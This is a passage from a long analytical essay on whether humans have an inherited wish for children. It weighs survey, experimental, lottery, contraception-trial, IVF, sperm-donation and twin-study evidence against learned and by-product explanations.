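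Lust and nurture came out as separate factors, with a correlation of about 0.06 in absolute value. People who strongly agree that sex is one of life's great rewards are hardly more or less likely than others to find satisfaction in keeping a child safe. Desires for sex and for care could therefore have evolved independently, as in the sex-and-care account.

The evidence for the list as a whole is weaker. On one measure of the model's fit to the data, where 1 is a perfect match, Aunger and colleagues had set 0.9 as the minimum for a good result. The full model scored 0.317. The score rose to 0.736 when they dropped the comfort motive, and to 0.866 when they kept only the three best statements for each of the other 14 motives. This shorter version did pass on a second measure.

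The list of 15 does not include a wish to have a child. Nurture is defined as promoting the interests of one's offspring or gene copies, which assumes that the offspring already exist. The analysis could not have found a separate wish for children, because the researchers had not written any statements to detect one. A statement about the importance of a career compared with having children fitted the nurture factor poorly, while statements about children's smiles and safety fitted it well. This faintly hints that the wish for children is separate from nurture, but one statement that mixes children with careers is weak evidence.

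Scales of parental care have the same gap. Castelli, Garau and Carraro (2023), in *Parenting motives*, gave 946 Italians 25 statements about babies and children that Buckels and colleagues published in 2015. Respondents say, for example, whether they want to hold newborns when they see them, and whether they would hurt someone who threatened a child. The statements fall into two main groups, nurturance and protection, and none concerns having a child in the future.

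The Italian results support the by-product view's assumption that people feel tenderness before they have children. On a five-point scale, parents averaged 3.86 and people without children 3.64. In a computer task with a smaller group of 174, people who scored higher on nurturance were somewhat quicker to "approach" pictures of infants than pictures of adults, but protection scores made no difference.

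Wanting children and caring for them are correlated across people. Tartakovsky and Mizrahi cite the 2015 study as finding that people who are more nurturing, warm and empathic have a stronger desire for children. In the American data, disliking looking after children and being sure of never having any belonged to the same factor. This could mean that the wish for a child grows out of tenderness, that two inherited desires tend to be strong in the same people, or that families who teach one also teach the other. A better test would put separate statements about caring for children who are present and about wanting a future child in the same questionnaire, and check whether they form one factor or two.

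### Learned or inherited

Even two clearly separate factors would not show that people inherited the second, because someone who learned to want a child and someone who inherited the wish may describe it in identical words. The singer Charli XCX, whose song about a friend's baby gave Rotkirch's 2026 article its title, told *Rolling Stone* about the fear of missing a purpose in life by not having a child. She put it down to "biological and social programming", but she could not know from the feeling alone how much came from each.

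The direct-want account predicts the longing almost everywhere, but these studies don't cover societies different enough to test that well. Brase and Brase studied students at an American university and internet volunteers. Castelli and colleagues found their respondents through personal contacts, and 70% of them were women. The Finnish surveys and the British study used samples meant to represent the population, but both countries are rich and have good access to contraception. Israel is also rich, although its birth rate is much higher.

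Memory is a further problem, especially in the Finnish data. A woman of 55 who reports when she first longed for a child may be thinking back more than thirty years. Parents may remember more longing than they felt, because it helps explain why they had a child they love, and people who never had children may play down the longing they felt. It is even harder for people to say whether a child was born "because of" the longing, since they would have to know what would have happened without it.

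Rotkirch reports from unpublished data that a much lower share of Finns had ever felt the longing in 2023 than in 2007, although its triggers were reported in similar proportions. Finland's total fertility rate also fell, from 1.87 in 2010 to 1.25 in 2024 (Anttila 2026, *Lastenhankinnan koetut edellytykset*). Genes cannot have changed enough in 16 years to explain the drop in reported longing, so the cause must lie in how people live, what they learn, or how they answer surveys.

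The learned-want account has a simple explanation, which is that parenthood lost some of its standing and so fewer people learned to long for it. On the direct-want account, the longing is inherited but may depend on cues such as a steady partner or friends with babies, which became scarcer. If so, the share of first longings that began with love or with a friend's baby should have fallen, unless the other occasions for a first longing became rarer to the same degree.

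The fall in births may also have caused some of the fall in longing. If many people first feel the longing while trying to conceive, some of those who never try may never feel it. Suppose that 60 men in 100 have felt the longing, and that 20 of them first felt it while trying for a child. If a quarter fewer men ever try, five of those 20 will never feel it, and the share drops to 55% even though men are just as prone to longing as before.

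The number of children that Finns consider ideal for themselves fell much less than the birth rate. Sorsa, Lehtonen and Rotkirch (2023), in *Kuka haluaa lapsia 2020-luvulla?*, put the average at about 2.3 in the first decade of the century and about two in 2022. In many people, a calm wish for two children seems to have outlasted the longing for a baby. Rotkirch called this longing a fertility incentive "of growing importance" in the title of a 2007 article, and that may still be true even though fewer people report the feeling. As accidental births become rarer and fewer couples have children simply because it is expected, a larger share of births depends on someone wanting a child.

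## Experiments on the wish for a child and on births

People who already want a baby tend to seek out babies, so a survey can't easily show whether the wish or the contact with babies came first. Rotkirch describes a Chinese study in which people who watched more baby videos online had a stronger wish for children, and suspects that most of them watched because they already liked babies. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees what. If the groups are large, they are much alike at the start, so any clear difference afterwards probably comes from what the experimenters did.

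### Pictures of parents and children

In *Baby fever*, Cavanaugh and Nelson-Coffey (2021) ran four studies with 1,093 childless adults aged 18 to 35. Some participants saw advertisements showing a parent and child having a good time, for example drawing or going to the park, and others saw the same advertisements with the child removed, according to a University of British Columbia press release also titled *Baby fever*. Those who saw the child reported a 22% stronger desire to have children.

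The size of the effect is hard to judge, because a percentage change on a rating scale depends on where the scale starts. For example, a rise in the average answer from 3.0 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 7 would be an increase of 22%. If the scale ran from 0 to 6, the same answers would be 2.0 and 2.66, an increase of 33%. The direction is more certain, since the desire rose in all four studies.

Participants who saw the child also felt more tenderness, sympathy and affection, and Cavanaugh and Nelson-Coffey conclude that these feelings increased the desire for children. The evidence for this step is weaker, because they assigned the pictures at random but could not assign the feelings. People who feel more tenderness at a picture of a child may already have wanted children more. Still, the sex-and-care account explains planned births by the same sequence, from tenderness to a wish for a child.

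In the second study, a third group saw children drawing on walls, fighting or having a meltdown on an aeroplane, with frustrated parents nearby. These pictures barely changed the desire for children. Cavanaugh suggested that such scenes may be funny to people who don't have to clean up afterwards, and said "with certainty" that they had not put anyone off. One comparison can't support that certainty, and tantrums are a mild example of what puts people off having children. The result counts slightly against the learned-want account, since people who learn the value of parenthood by watching parents should learn from unhappy ones too. But most adults already know that children have tantrums, so the pictures may have taught them little.

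The one study that checked found that the stronger desire was still present three days later. Cavanaugh and Nelson-Coffey call the influence temporary, but suggest that small changes could add up because people see so many pictures of children on social media. The effect could equally fade as people get used to the pictures. No study followed participants long enough to show whether higher questionnaire ratings led to more births.

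This response to pictures could be an evolved signal about timing, like the triggers that Brase and Brase asked about. It also fits social learning, because an advertisement presents family life as something attractive people choose. Experimenters could begin to separate the two explanations by showing the same baby with parents whom viewers admire and with parents whom they don't. If tenderness toward the baby causes the response, the parents should make little difference.

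In *The Empathy Channel in Fertility*, Galiani and Sosa (2026) model what would happen if seeing babies made people want them. In their economic model, each birth slightly increases other people's desire for children, so a fall in births weakens that desire in the next generation. They consider a rise in the cost of raising children that would reduce births by 17.4% if desires stayed the same, and find that births fall by 20.1% when the effect of seeing fewer babies is included. On these figures, that effect accounts for about 13% of the total decline, but the share ranges from 3% to 33% depending on how strong the effect is.

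Galiani and Sosa take that strength from studies of how births spread among relatives, friends and colleagues. In Norwegian registers, for instance, the birth of a sibling's child more than doubled a person's chance of having a first child in a given period. These studies can't separate the effect of tenderness from those of imitation, advice or shared babysitting. Galiani and Sosa's evidence for a specifically biological effect comes from laboratory work, such as a brain-imaging study of women who had never given birth, in which faces with more babyish features produced more activity in a part of the brain involved in reward. That is good evidence that people find babies rewarding before they become parents, but we can infer little from it about whether they then decide to have one.

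### Reminders of death

Other experimenters have tried to change people's wish for children without showing them any. Terror management theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that people cope with knowing they will die by attaching themselves to things that will outlast them. If so, thinking about death might make them want more children. *From the Grave to the Cradle* (Wisman and Goldenberg, 2005) tested this on students at the Free University of Amsterdam, whose average age was about 21. Some wrote about how their own death made them feel and what would happen to them when they died. Others wrote about watching television or visiting the dentist. They all then filled in a questionnaire about their mood, which gave the thoughts of death time to recede, and said how many children they would like "in your fantasy" and "in reality". The averages of the two answers were as follows.

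| Experiment | Control topic | Men, control | Men, death | Women, control | Women, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Television | 2.00 | 2.78 | 2.53 | 2.30 |
| 2 | Dentist | 2.13 | 2.87 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| 3 | Dentist | 1.91 | 2.85 | 2.42 | 2.03 |

Across these experiments, which included 132 men, those in the control groups wanted about 2.0 children and those who had thought about death wanted 2.8. This is a very large effect for a few minutes of writing, and the groups had only 19 to 27 men each. Women wanted slightly fewer children after thinking about death, although in the first two experiments the difference could easily have been due to chance.

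Wisman and Goldenberg thought that women held back from wanting more children because children threatened their careers, which also give life meaning. In the third experiment, the desired number of children fell among the women most committed to a career. In the fourth, 80 women read an invented newspaper article that described motherhood and career success as either compatible or incompatible. Among those who read that the two were compatible, women who had thought about death wanted 2.75 children on average, and women who had thought about television wanted 2.05.

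This looks like the effect found in men, but the comparison is doubtful. Women who thought about television and read the *discouraging* article also wanted 2.75 children, and Wisman and Goldenberg said they weren't sure why. The encouraging article apparently made women in the control group want fewer children. The apparent effect of thinking about death may therefore come from an unusually low number in the control group.

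In *Life after death* (2008), Paul Mathews and Rebecca Sear tested whether thinking about death affects how many children people want. They asked students at the London School of Economics about children, and half of the students answered questions about death first. Times Higher Education's *Mortal men want more children* (2008) reports that 872 students took part, and that men's answers averaged 2.52 children if they were asked about death first and 2.29 if they were not. Women's answers did not differ significantly. In a follow-up with nearly 3,000 students at universities in southern England, Mathews (2010), in *From Grave to Cradle*, found that questions about adult deaths raised men's ideal number from 2.37 to 2.56. After adjustment for age, religion and other characteristics, the increase was 0.28, which was barely statistically significant. Women again showed no increase, and questions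 about dental health had no clear effect on either sex.

Men's answers moved in the same direction in all three sets of experiments, but the effect shrank from about 0.8 of a child in Amsterdam to about 0.2 in the English studies, equivalent to one man in five naming one more child than he otherwise would. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, because those that find large effects are more likely to be published. The English studies also used a milder reminder of death, asking questions such as how old people expected to be when they died instead of having them write an essay on their own death.

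Mathews also asked some students about the deaths of children. After adjustment for background characteristics, these questions lowered the ideal number of children by 0.37 for men and 0.22 for women, although demographers have long argued that parents have more babies where many children die. The women's unadjusted average rose from 2.30 to 2.53. Adjustment should not reverse the direction of a randomised comparison, so the result for women is unreliable.

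The effects of reminders of death are also in doubt outside research on the wish for children. A review of 277 experiments on the theory found medium to large effects on average. But when 21 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment, which tested whether thoughts of death make Americans favour someone who praises their country, they found no effect. That project did not measure the wish for children, but it makes the Amsterdam results harder to trust because those experiments used the same method. Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that statistical corrections cannot repair a literature made up largely of small, selectively published studies.

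Even if the effect on men is real, it fits poorly with the idea of evolved timing. Rotkirch expects young women to be especially sensitive to signs of when to have a child, yet the reminders affected only men. In experiments on when people want children, thoughts of death made those who grew up relatively poor want them sooner and those who grew up relatively wealthy want to wait. An inherited strategy that adjusts to circumstances could produce that pattern, but so could what people learned in poor and wealthy families.

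Wisman and Goldenberg themselves doubted that people evolved a special mechanism for wanting offspring, and preferred to see children as one way of giving life meaning, an idea close to the "legacy drive". Their third experiment gives some evidence that the wish for children is separate from sexual desire. Thoughts of death reduced the desire for sex but increased men's wish for children, and students with a stronger desire for sex wanted fewer children. The last result may partly reflect a difference between the sexes, because the analysis combined men and women, and the men in the control group wanted fewer children than the women did.

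The Covid-19 pandemic reminded whole populations of death. Nitsche and Lee (2022), in *Emotion and Fertility in Times of Disaster*, compared how many children 746 Germans ideally wanted before the pandemic and in mid-2020. About three-quarters kept the same number, 12% raised it and 14% lowered it. People who felt more anxious or angry were more likely to have raised it, but worries about health, which are closer to a fear of death, made no clear difference. The study did not assign these emotions at random, so something else may explain both the emotions and the change in wishes.

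### Deaths, income and lottery winnings

Actual births are better evidence than stated wishes, but researchers can't experiment with deaths in the family. The Finnish register study by Berg, Lawson and Rotkirch (2020) instead compared people with different life experiences. It linked family deaths to earlier first births, and greater loss of income to later ones. The link with deaths held for both women and men, unlike the effect of the reminders.

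However, poorer families tend to have both more early deaths and earlier births, so some of the link may come from circumstances the researchers did not fully account for. The study included only people who became parents, so it measured the timing of first births and cannot show whether a death made anyone more likely to have a child.

Rotkirch says that a relative's death could hasten a birth either because it signals a short life or because it removes someone who would have helped, and that the registers can't separate the two explanations. But Rotkirch also counts having helpful relatives as a reason to have a child now, so under the hypothesis either gaining or losing a helper could hasten a birth.

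In the study, the best age for women from well-off families to have a first child, judged only by income, would have been 32.2, but mothers from such families had theirs at 29.2 on average. One would expect this if they wanted a child for reasons other than income. They may also have worried about declining fertility, followed their friends' example, or not known how much more they would earn by waiting.

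Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because luck decides who gets the money among people with the same chance of winning. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Fortunate Families?*, followed Swedish lottery players who won large sums. Men who won were more likely to marry, had more children, and were probably less likely to divorce. For women, the only clear effect was a higher risk of divorce in the first years after winning.

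If a lack of money were the main thing stopping people from having the children they wanted, women who won should have had more children too. Men who won may have had more children less because they could afford them than because wealth made it easier to find a wife. The result could also reflect bargaining within couples. Bergstrom suggested that men evolved to want more children than women do and that a couple's births are a compromise. On that view, births should rise when the husband wins and fall when the wife does. The Swedish data fit the predicted rise but show no clear fall.

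The lottery study measures births, and because winning is random, it can separate the effect of wealth from the traits of people who become wealthy. It cannot show how much anyone wanted a child, because winning a lottery changes far more than the household budget.

### Free contraception in Burkina Faso

A field trial in West Africa made it easier to avoid having children, rather than trying to make people want them. In *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2024) studied 14,545 households in 499 villages in rural Burkina Faso, where women have nearly five children on average. They chose 50 of 100 public health centres at random. Women in villages served by those centres received vouchers for free contraception, and women in villages served by the other 50 received a 10% discount. The participants were married women aged 17 to 35 who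 lived with their husbands, did not know themselves to be pregnant and had no baby under six months old.

The vouchers lasted three years, from 2018 to 2021, and covered implants, injections, pills and treatment for side effects. They were a substantial gift, since having an implant inserted cost about five dollars and having it removed about four, and half the rural population lived on 250 dollars a year or less. The researchers surveyed 87% of the women at the end, despite the pandemic and a rise in terrorism.

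Over the three years, 62% of the women with the discount gave birth. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among those offered free contraception, but this difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with effects from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.7. The share of women using contraception did not change either. Women with free vouchers were slightly more likely to use them (17% against 14%), but the vouchers mostly paid for contraception that women would have bought anyway.

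The trial therefore shows that price did not keep births high. Other obstacles may still have led to some unwanted births, but the women's answers suggest that most births were wanted. At the start, 92% wanted another child. The average woman had been pregnant 3.5 times and wanted six children in all, while husbands wanted nine.

Some births probably came sooner than women wished. Only 35% of the women wanted a child within the next two years, and about 40% had what family planners call an "unmet need", meaning that they did not want a pregnancy soon but used no modern contraception. Yet free contraception did not significantly reduce births among women with an unmet need, or among those who had said they couldn't afford contraception. The largest estimated fall, 3.2 percentage points, was among women who lived close to a health centre, and even this could be due to chance.

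Dupas and colleagues also tried to change how many children people wanted. They held debates or showed a film about large families in some villages, and gave some households figures showing that fewer children now died. Parents guessed that about 20 in 100 children would die before the age of five, but the true number was about 10. If parents were having extra babies as insurance against deaths, the correct figure might have reduced births. But most parents did not revise their estimates, so the trial could not test whether it would. Nearly a third of the women had lost a child, and that experience may have influenced their estimates more than a chart did.

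The result is hard to reconcile with Potts's claim that family size falls in every society once people can freely get contraception and safe abortion. The experiment is not a complete test, since it lasted three years and did not include free abortion, but if Potts were right, births should have fallen at least somewhat. Women who could get free contraception went on having children, as the direct-want account predicts. They also had practical reasons to want children. Dupas and colleagues think large families may be a sensible choice where people have little savings, insurance or secure property, since children can support their parents later. A woman might want six children for that reason without having inherited any wish for a child. The number six probably also depends a good deal on local custom.

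*The Media or the Message* (2023) reports on a second experiment in Burkina Faso, in which 8 of 16 local radio stations, chosen at random, ran a family-planning campaign for two and a half years. In the campaign areas, use of modern contraception rose by 5.9 percentage points and births fell by 10%. The campaign changed what people believed about contraception, but not how many children they wanted, and it encouraged women who already used contraception to use it more consistently. It evidently prevented some pregnancies that making contraception free had not. Since women still wanted as many children as before, the births it prevented would probably have been unwanted or too soon, and some of these women may still have the same number of children, spaced further apart.

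## Behaviour where sex and childbearing are separate

If people wanted only to have sex and care for infants already born, most births should be accidents wherever contraception is reliable. The trial in Burkina Faso tested this for three years, and people in rich countries have had the pill for about sixty years. Nearly all American women use contraception at some point, according to the CDC, the country's public health agency. In 2022–2023, 54.3% of women aged 15 to 49 were using it, and the rest included women who were pregnant, trying to conceive or not having sex.

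### Planned births and accidents

An American survey programme asks women who have recently had a baby how they felt, just before they became pregnant, about having a pregnancy. Madden, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors for and outcomes after unintended pregnancy*, analysed the answers of 172,565 mothers who gave birth between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 60.0% had wanted to be pregnant then or sooner, 18.7% had wanted it later, 15.1% had not been sure what they wanted, and 6.2% had not wanted a pregnancy then or ever. By convention, researchers call the first group's pregnancies intended and all the others unintended, which puts a woman who would have preferred to wait a year in the same category as a woman who never wanted a child.

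*Twenty Years of Change in Unintended Births* (Guzzo, 2021) uses another national survey, which asks several questions about each birth. Of births in 2014–2018, 69% were on time, up from 62% in 2005–2009. About 20% were mistimed, meaning the mother wanted the child but not so soon, and 12% were unwanted, meaning she had wanted no children or no more. *Trends and Levels in Men's and Women's Fertility Goals* (Badolato and Hayford, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that only 55% of recent births to women and 61% of those to men came at the right time in 2018. However, these shares exclude births that came later than the parent had wanted, which were not accidents.

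If 60% to 69% of American births are still intended, the total fertility rate of 1.57 includes roughly 0.9 to 1.1 planned children per woman. Births to women who had wanted no child, or no more, add only 0.1 to 0.2. The rest are children who came too soon or whose mothers had been unsure.

European figures are mostly higher. In France in 2016, parents had planned 78% of births, according to *Pregnancy planning and acceptance and maternal psychological distress during pregnancy*, although about one in sixteen of these was unwelcome by the time the mother was pregnant. Another 10.5% were unplanned but welcome, and 11.8% were neither planned nor welcome. Hall, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of the London Measure of Unplanned Pregnancy in routine antenatal care*, scored pregnancies from 0 to 12 at three London hospitals. The six questions covered contraception in the month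 of conception, timing, the woman's intentions, her desire for a baby, discussion with her partner, and preparations for pregnancy. Depending on the hospital, 70% to 84% of pregnancies scored 10 or more, which counts as planned, and 1% to 3% scored 3 or less. The 70% figure is probably the most reliable, because that hospital required every woman to answer.

Mothers may not want to say that a pregnancy was a mistake once the baby is born, so these surveys probably undercount accidents. Brzozowska, Buber-Ennser and Riederer (2021), in *Didn't Plan One but got One*, instead used surveys that asked people about their plans and interviewed them again three or four years later. They studied 2,067 people in six countries who had had a child in between. About 10% of those in Austria, France and Italy, and about 30% of those in Bulgaria, Hungary and Poland, had not intended to have the child or had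 intended to have it later. This method can overcount accidents, because it includes births to people who changed their minds between interviews. But the study also left out teenagers and people without a lasting partner, who have more accidents than most. Under both methods, most births count as planned.

Some accidental births also involve a choice. *Having a child without wanting to?*, a study based on a Swedish survey, cites American estimates that 42% of unintended pregnancies end in abortion and 44% in a live birth. Some of the women who gave birth could not get an abortion or objected to it, but others decided they wanted the baby. That decision could come from a wish for children, but it could equally come from tenderness toward a child already on the way.

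The wish for a child seems to weaken once people have one or two. In Guzzo's figures, just over half of the unwanted births were third births, whereas about three-quarters of the on-time births were first or second ones. Madden and colleagues found that the odds of an undesired pregnancy were about five times as high for mothers with at least three earlier births as for first-time mothers, after adjustment for age, income and other characteristics. An inherited wish could produce this pattern, but so could a norm of two children.

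These figures rule out the idea that people in rich countries have babies only because they have sex, but they do not show why people decide to have children. The sex-and-care account can still attribute planned births to expected tenderness, but that expectation then has to explain most births. The learned-want account does not have this difficulty. Brzozowska and colleagues note that social pressure to have a child tends to be stronger in eastern and southern Europe, and suggest that it may inflate the number of people who say they intend to have one.

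### Couples who cannot conceive

Many couples go to great lengths to overcome infertility. If they wanted only sex, they would welcome it, because it lets them have sex without births or the trouble of contraception.

Bögl, Moshfegh and colleagues (2024), in *The Economics of Infertility*, used medical, tax and birth records for the whole population of Sweden. They counted a woman as infertile if she had no children and started fertility treatment, and estimated that this would happen to one woman in eight at 2018 rates. The cheapest treatment is a drug that regulates ovulation. The most demanding is in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Doctors stimulate the ovaries with hormones, remove eggs, fertilise them outside the body and place an embryo in the womb. NBER's summary of the research, *Effects of Insurance Coverage on Infertility Treatments, Childbearing, and Wellbeing*, reports that the share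 of Swedish births involving any of these treatments rose from 2% to 10% between 1995 and 2010. At one of the London hospitals that Hall and colleagues studied, a tenth of the pregnant women had conceived with fertility treatment.

Bögl and colleagues used Swedish insurance rules to estimate how much couples were willing to pay for IVF. Public insurance covers three cycles for childless women up to an age limit that used to vary by region. A couple paid about $330 in fees if the woman was below the limit and the full price if she was above it, which was about $8,800 for a typical course, or roughly two months of an average couple's disposable income. Waiting lists are long and women cannot predict when they will need treatment, so those just below and just above the limit should be similar. The number of childless women starting IVF each month fell at the limit from about 24 in 10,000 to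 12 in 10,000.

A price rise of about $8,450 therefore halved demand. If demand continued to fall in a straight line, a rise of about twice that would reduce it to zero. Bögl and colleagues conclude that couples would pay at most $16,741, a third of a year's disposable income, for a course with about a 40% chance of a child. That is about $42,000 for each child born.

This maximum is a poor guide to the typical couple. Debora Spar, a Harvard professor who studied the fertility industry, said in Harvard Magazine's *The Baby Business* that demand among people who want children and can't have them is "probably deeper and stronger than anything else". Yet about half of the Swedish women who would have started IVF at the subsidised price did not start at the full price, and some of them must have been able to pay.

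Lack of cash was probably part of the reason. Raising a child in Sweden costs parents about $135,000, and IVF adds only about 6% to that. Couples prepared to pay for a child over 18 years should seldom be put off by the price of IVF unless they have to pay it all at once. The poorest tenth of couples would pay up to 5.5 months of their income, and the richest tenth 3.1 months. Bögl and colleagues estimate that lack of cash accounts for a third of the fall in demand among the poorest, on the strong assumption that rich and poor would otherwise respond to the price in the same way. The wish for a child looks substantial from these figures, but for many couples it competes with other things they want, which is consistent with the direct-want account.

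Bögl and colleagues also studied people who want a child and do not get one, by following women who had conceived within three years of starting treatment. About 80% of these first pregnancies ended in a live birth and 20% in a miscarriage or stillbirth. Which outcome a woman had was largely a matter of chance. Before the pregnancy, use of drugs for depression and anxiety was rising at a similar rate in both groups. Two years after it, women who had lost the pregnancy were 16% more likely than the others to have taken such drugs. For those who were still childless after five years, the difference was 48%, or about 12 extra women in every 100. Their partners also took more of these drugs. After ten years, 30% of the married couples who remained childless had divorced, compared with 20% of those whose first pregnancy succeeded.

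A miscarriage is distressing in itself, so these differences might not come from childlessness. But when the researchers compared women who conceived within three months of starting treatment with women who did not, the results were generally similar. Among women who remained childless, distress may also have caused some of the childlessness, because a woman who becomes depressed, or whose marriage is failing, may stop trying for a child. This cannot explain the 16%, which includes every woman who lost the first pregnancy, whether or not she later had a child.

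Mothers' earnings fell by 56% around the birth and took about seven years to catch up with those of childless women. Although the childless women earned more in those years, they were still more likely to need mental health treatment.

The sex-and-care account does not easily explain this distress, since these couples have no infant to feel tender toward and nothing prevents them from having sex. Its defenders could say the couples grieve for the tenderness they had looked forward to. A defender of the learned-want account could say that people brought up to expect children feel they have failed, or dread relatives' questions. Prescription records don't show whether the distress is grief or shame.

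The women in these studies are also a selected group. They were older and better educated than other childless women and earned nearly twice as much, though much of that is due to age. More importantly, they all wanted a child enough to see a doctor. The results therefore show what happens when people with a fairly strong wish for a child cannot fulfil it, not how common that wish is. Even in this group, about 14% of the women tried only the milder treatments and, two years later, had neither moved on to IVF nor had a child. Some may have run out of money or separated, but others probably came to accept childlessness. Seven in ten of the marriages that remained childless lasted at least ten years.

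### Same-sex couples and adoption

Same-sex couples cannot have a child by accident. If the wish for children were only a by-product of desire for the opposite sex, few gay men and lesbians would have it. Widmer, Knabben and colleagues (2023), in *Motives for desiring children among individuals of different sexual–romantic orientations*, surveyed 641 childless adults in Switzerland in 2018. Among gay and lesbian respondents, 58% wanted children, compared with 85% of heterosexual respondents. Twenty-five of the 84 asexual respondents, who feel no sexual attraction to anyone, also wanted a child, which is hard to explain if the wish depends on sexual desire.

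The survey also asked respondents to rate statements about their motives from 1 to 5. Among those who wanted children, emotional stability and meaning in life scored between 3.1 and 3.5 in all four groups large enough to compare, while social recognition scored between 1.4 and 1.6. Gay men and lesbians apparently want children for much the same reasons as other people.

Social pressure is less likely to explain why gay people want children than why heterosexual couples do. Few families press a gay son to have children, and respondents who weren't heterosexual worried more about hostile reactions if they became parents. However, gay people grow up in the same culture as everyone else, and may learn to value parenthood before they know their orientation. If the desire for children is learned, that can also explain why fewer gay people have it, since others expect them to have children less.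 Alternatively, they may give up the wish because it looks hard to fulfil. Same-sex couples could not adopt jointly in Switzerland until 2022, and in 2018 they made up 1.2% of couples there but only 0.1% of families with a child under 25.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Widmer and colleagues recruited people through social media, personal contacts and gay and lesbian organisations, and people who think a lot about having children may have been more likely to answer. The average age was 27, so most respondents were describing hopes rather than plans.

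Adoption separates the wish for a child from both sex and genes. Tenderness toward a particular infant can explain why people come to love an adopted child, but not why they applied to adopt, because applicants usually spend months or years on interviews, forms and waiting before they meet the child. The direct-want account predicts this desire for a child they have not met, although applicants may also expect to feel tenderness or have learned to value family life.

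Most people nevertheless prefer a biological child. Of the heterosexual respondents in the Swiss survey who wanted children, 94% preferred a biological child with a partner. Gay men and lesbians were more divided. About 32% preferred to use donated sperm or eggs, 31% to adopt and 9% to foster. The difficulty of adoption may explain some of the preference for biological children, but the preference is so strong among heterosexual people that relatedness itself probably matters to them.

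### Children to raise and copies of genes

Sperm donation, the reverse of adoption, gives a man genetic children without the work of raising them. A man who has two children at home and ten more through a clinic has six times as many genetic children as he would have had without donating. In evolutionary terms, this is a very large gain for a few clinic visits, some medical tests and a little embarrassment.

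Clinics in many countries pay men to donate sperm. If men wanted to spread their genes, they would compete to donate, and clinics could charge them. Infertile couples, meanwhile, pay thousands of dollars for a 40% chance of one child they can bring up. When the man is infertile, some couples use a donor's sperm, and the infertile man raises a child who carries none of his genes.

A few men donate sperm on a huge scale. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered one to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children. These men are rare enough to make the news. If the desire to father so many children were common, there would be thousands of such donors.

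There are other reasons why few men donate sperm. Many countries limit the number of families a donor can help, and some let the children learn his identity as adults. A wife or girlfriend may object, and many men never think of donating. But infertile couples face larger obstacles, and a man who badly wanted more descendants would think of it. The simplest explanation is that most men have no desire for genetic children raised by strangers.

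There was little selection pressure for men to want children they would not raise. Until recently, a man could father such children only by having sex, so sexual desire was enough to produce them. A desire for children he never saw would also have had nothing to respond to, whereas a man can see a child growing up in his home.

Some people think that humans do want descendants as such. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an online essay about whether human evolution is a good analogy for AI training, argues that humans have a "deeper drive to procreate", and gives the old nobility's concern with bloodlines as an example. One reader replied that people obviously pass up chances to make their genes more common, and often know that they are doing so. Noble families also support the essay's argument less well than they seem to, because they mostly wanted legitimate heirs to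 carry on a title and an estate. A lord's illegitimate children carried just as many of his genes but usually counted for much less.

The essayist was about to have a child, "planned for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate". Many parents would probably say the same. This suggests that people can want a child without having a further goal in mind, such as tenderness, an heir or passing on their genes. But people often can't explain wishes they learned early in life either, so being unable to explain the wish doesn't show that it is innate.

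The preference for biological children shows that people care somewhat about genetic relatedness. Parents who care more for their own children than for other people's leave more descendants, so selection would favour this concern. Many cultures also teach people to value blood ties. But people seem to care about relatedness mainly in the children they bring up. A man may insist on IVF because he wants a child who is biologically his, yet never consider donating sperm to have more biological children.

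## Twin and genetic studies of family size and the wish for children

To find out whether genes influence family size, researchers check whether relatives who share more genes have families of more similar size, usually by comparing twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together in one home, so if identical twins end up with more similar numbers of children than fraternal twins do, genes probably account for some of the variation.

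Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences between people. A rough estimate is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. In *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001) studied Danish twins born between 1953 and 1959. According to Mills and Tropf (2015) in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, these twins' correlation in number of children was about 0.30 for identical pairs and 0.13 for fraternal pairs. This gives a rough heritability of 0.34, and a fuller statistical model gave about 0.30 for both sexes.

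The other 70% of the variation came from things twins don't share, such as their partners and luck, and from errors in the data. Growing up in the same home had no detectable effect once genes were accounted for. This counts against a version of the learned-want account in which each family teaches its own children how much to value parenthood. But if all Danes learn to want two children, a twin study can't detect it, because it doesn't make one pair of twins differ from another.

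Twin studies may overstate genetic influence if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. However, Kohler and Rodgers (2003), in *Education, Fertility, and Heritability*, point to studies of twins who were mistaken about which kind they were. Their resemblance generally matched their true type, not the type they believed they were. A harder problem for studies of family size is that siblings may influence each other's childbearing, as the Norwegian registers suggest. If identical twins are closer than fraternal twins and copy each other more, the copying will look like a genetic effect.

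### Why heritability near zero seemed likely

Few researchers looked for genetic effects on births until the 1990s, partly because of a theorem that the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Many took it to imply that the heritability of fertility should be about zero. If one version of a gene leads its carriers to raise more children, it becomes more common each generation until nearly everyone has it, and then it no longer explains any difference between people. Longer and stronger selection leaves less variation.

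Fisher estimated the heritability of family size at 40%, based on a correlation of 0.20 between parents' and children's family sizes among about 2,000 British aristocrats. His calculation assumed that the parents passed on nothing relevant except genes, which is hard to believe because aristocrats also passed on money, schooling and religion.

Rodgers, Hunter and Kohler, in *Linking Fertility Expectations to Fertility Outcomes Biometrically*, note that the prediction of zero holds only if nothing disturbs the process. Mutation keeps adding new variation, and some genes are an advantage only while they are rare. Contraception also disturbs the process, because genes that had little effect on births before it may matter a good deal once people can decide whether to have children.

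### Danish births over a century

Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen (1999), in *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?*, studied Danish twins born from 1870 to 1910 and from 1953 to 1964. Genes accounted for about 30% to 50% of the variation in number of children among women born in the 1880s and after 1955, and for much less among women born earlier or in between. Among the earlier cohorts, heritability rose from almost nothing to about 0.40 and fell back within a short time. The women born in the 1880s had their families as Danish couples were starting to limit births within marriage. The later group had the pill and looser norms about marriage and motherhood.

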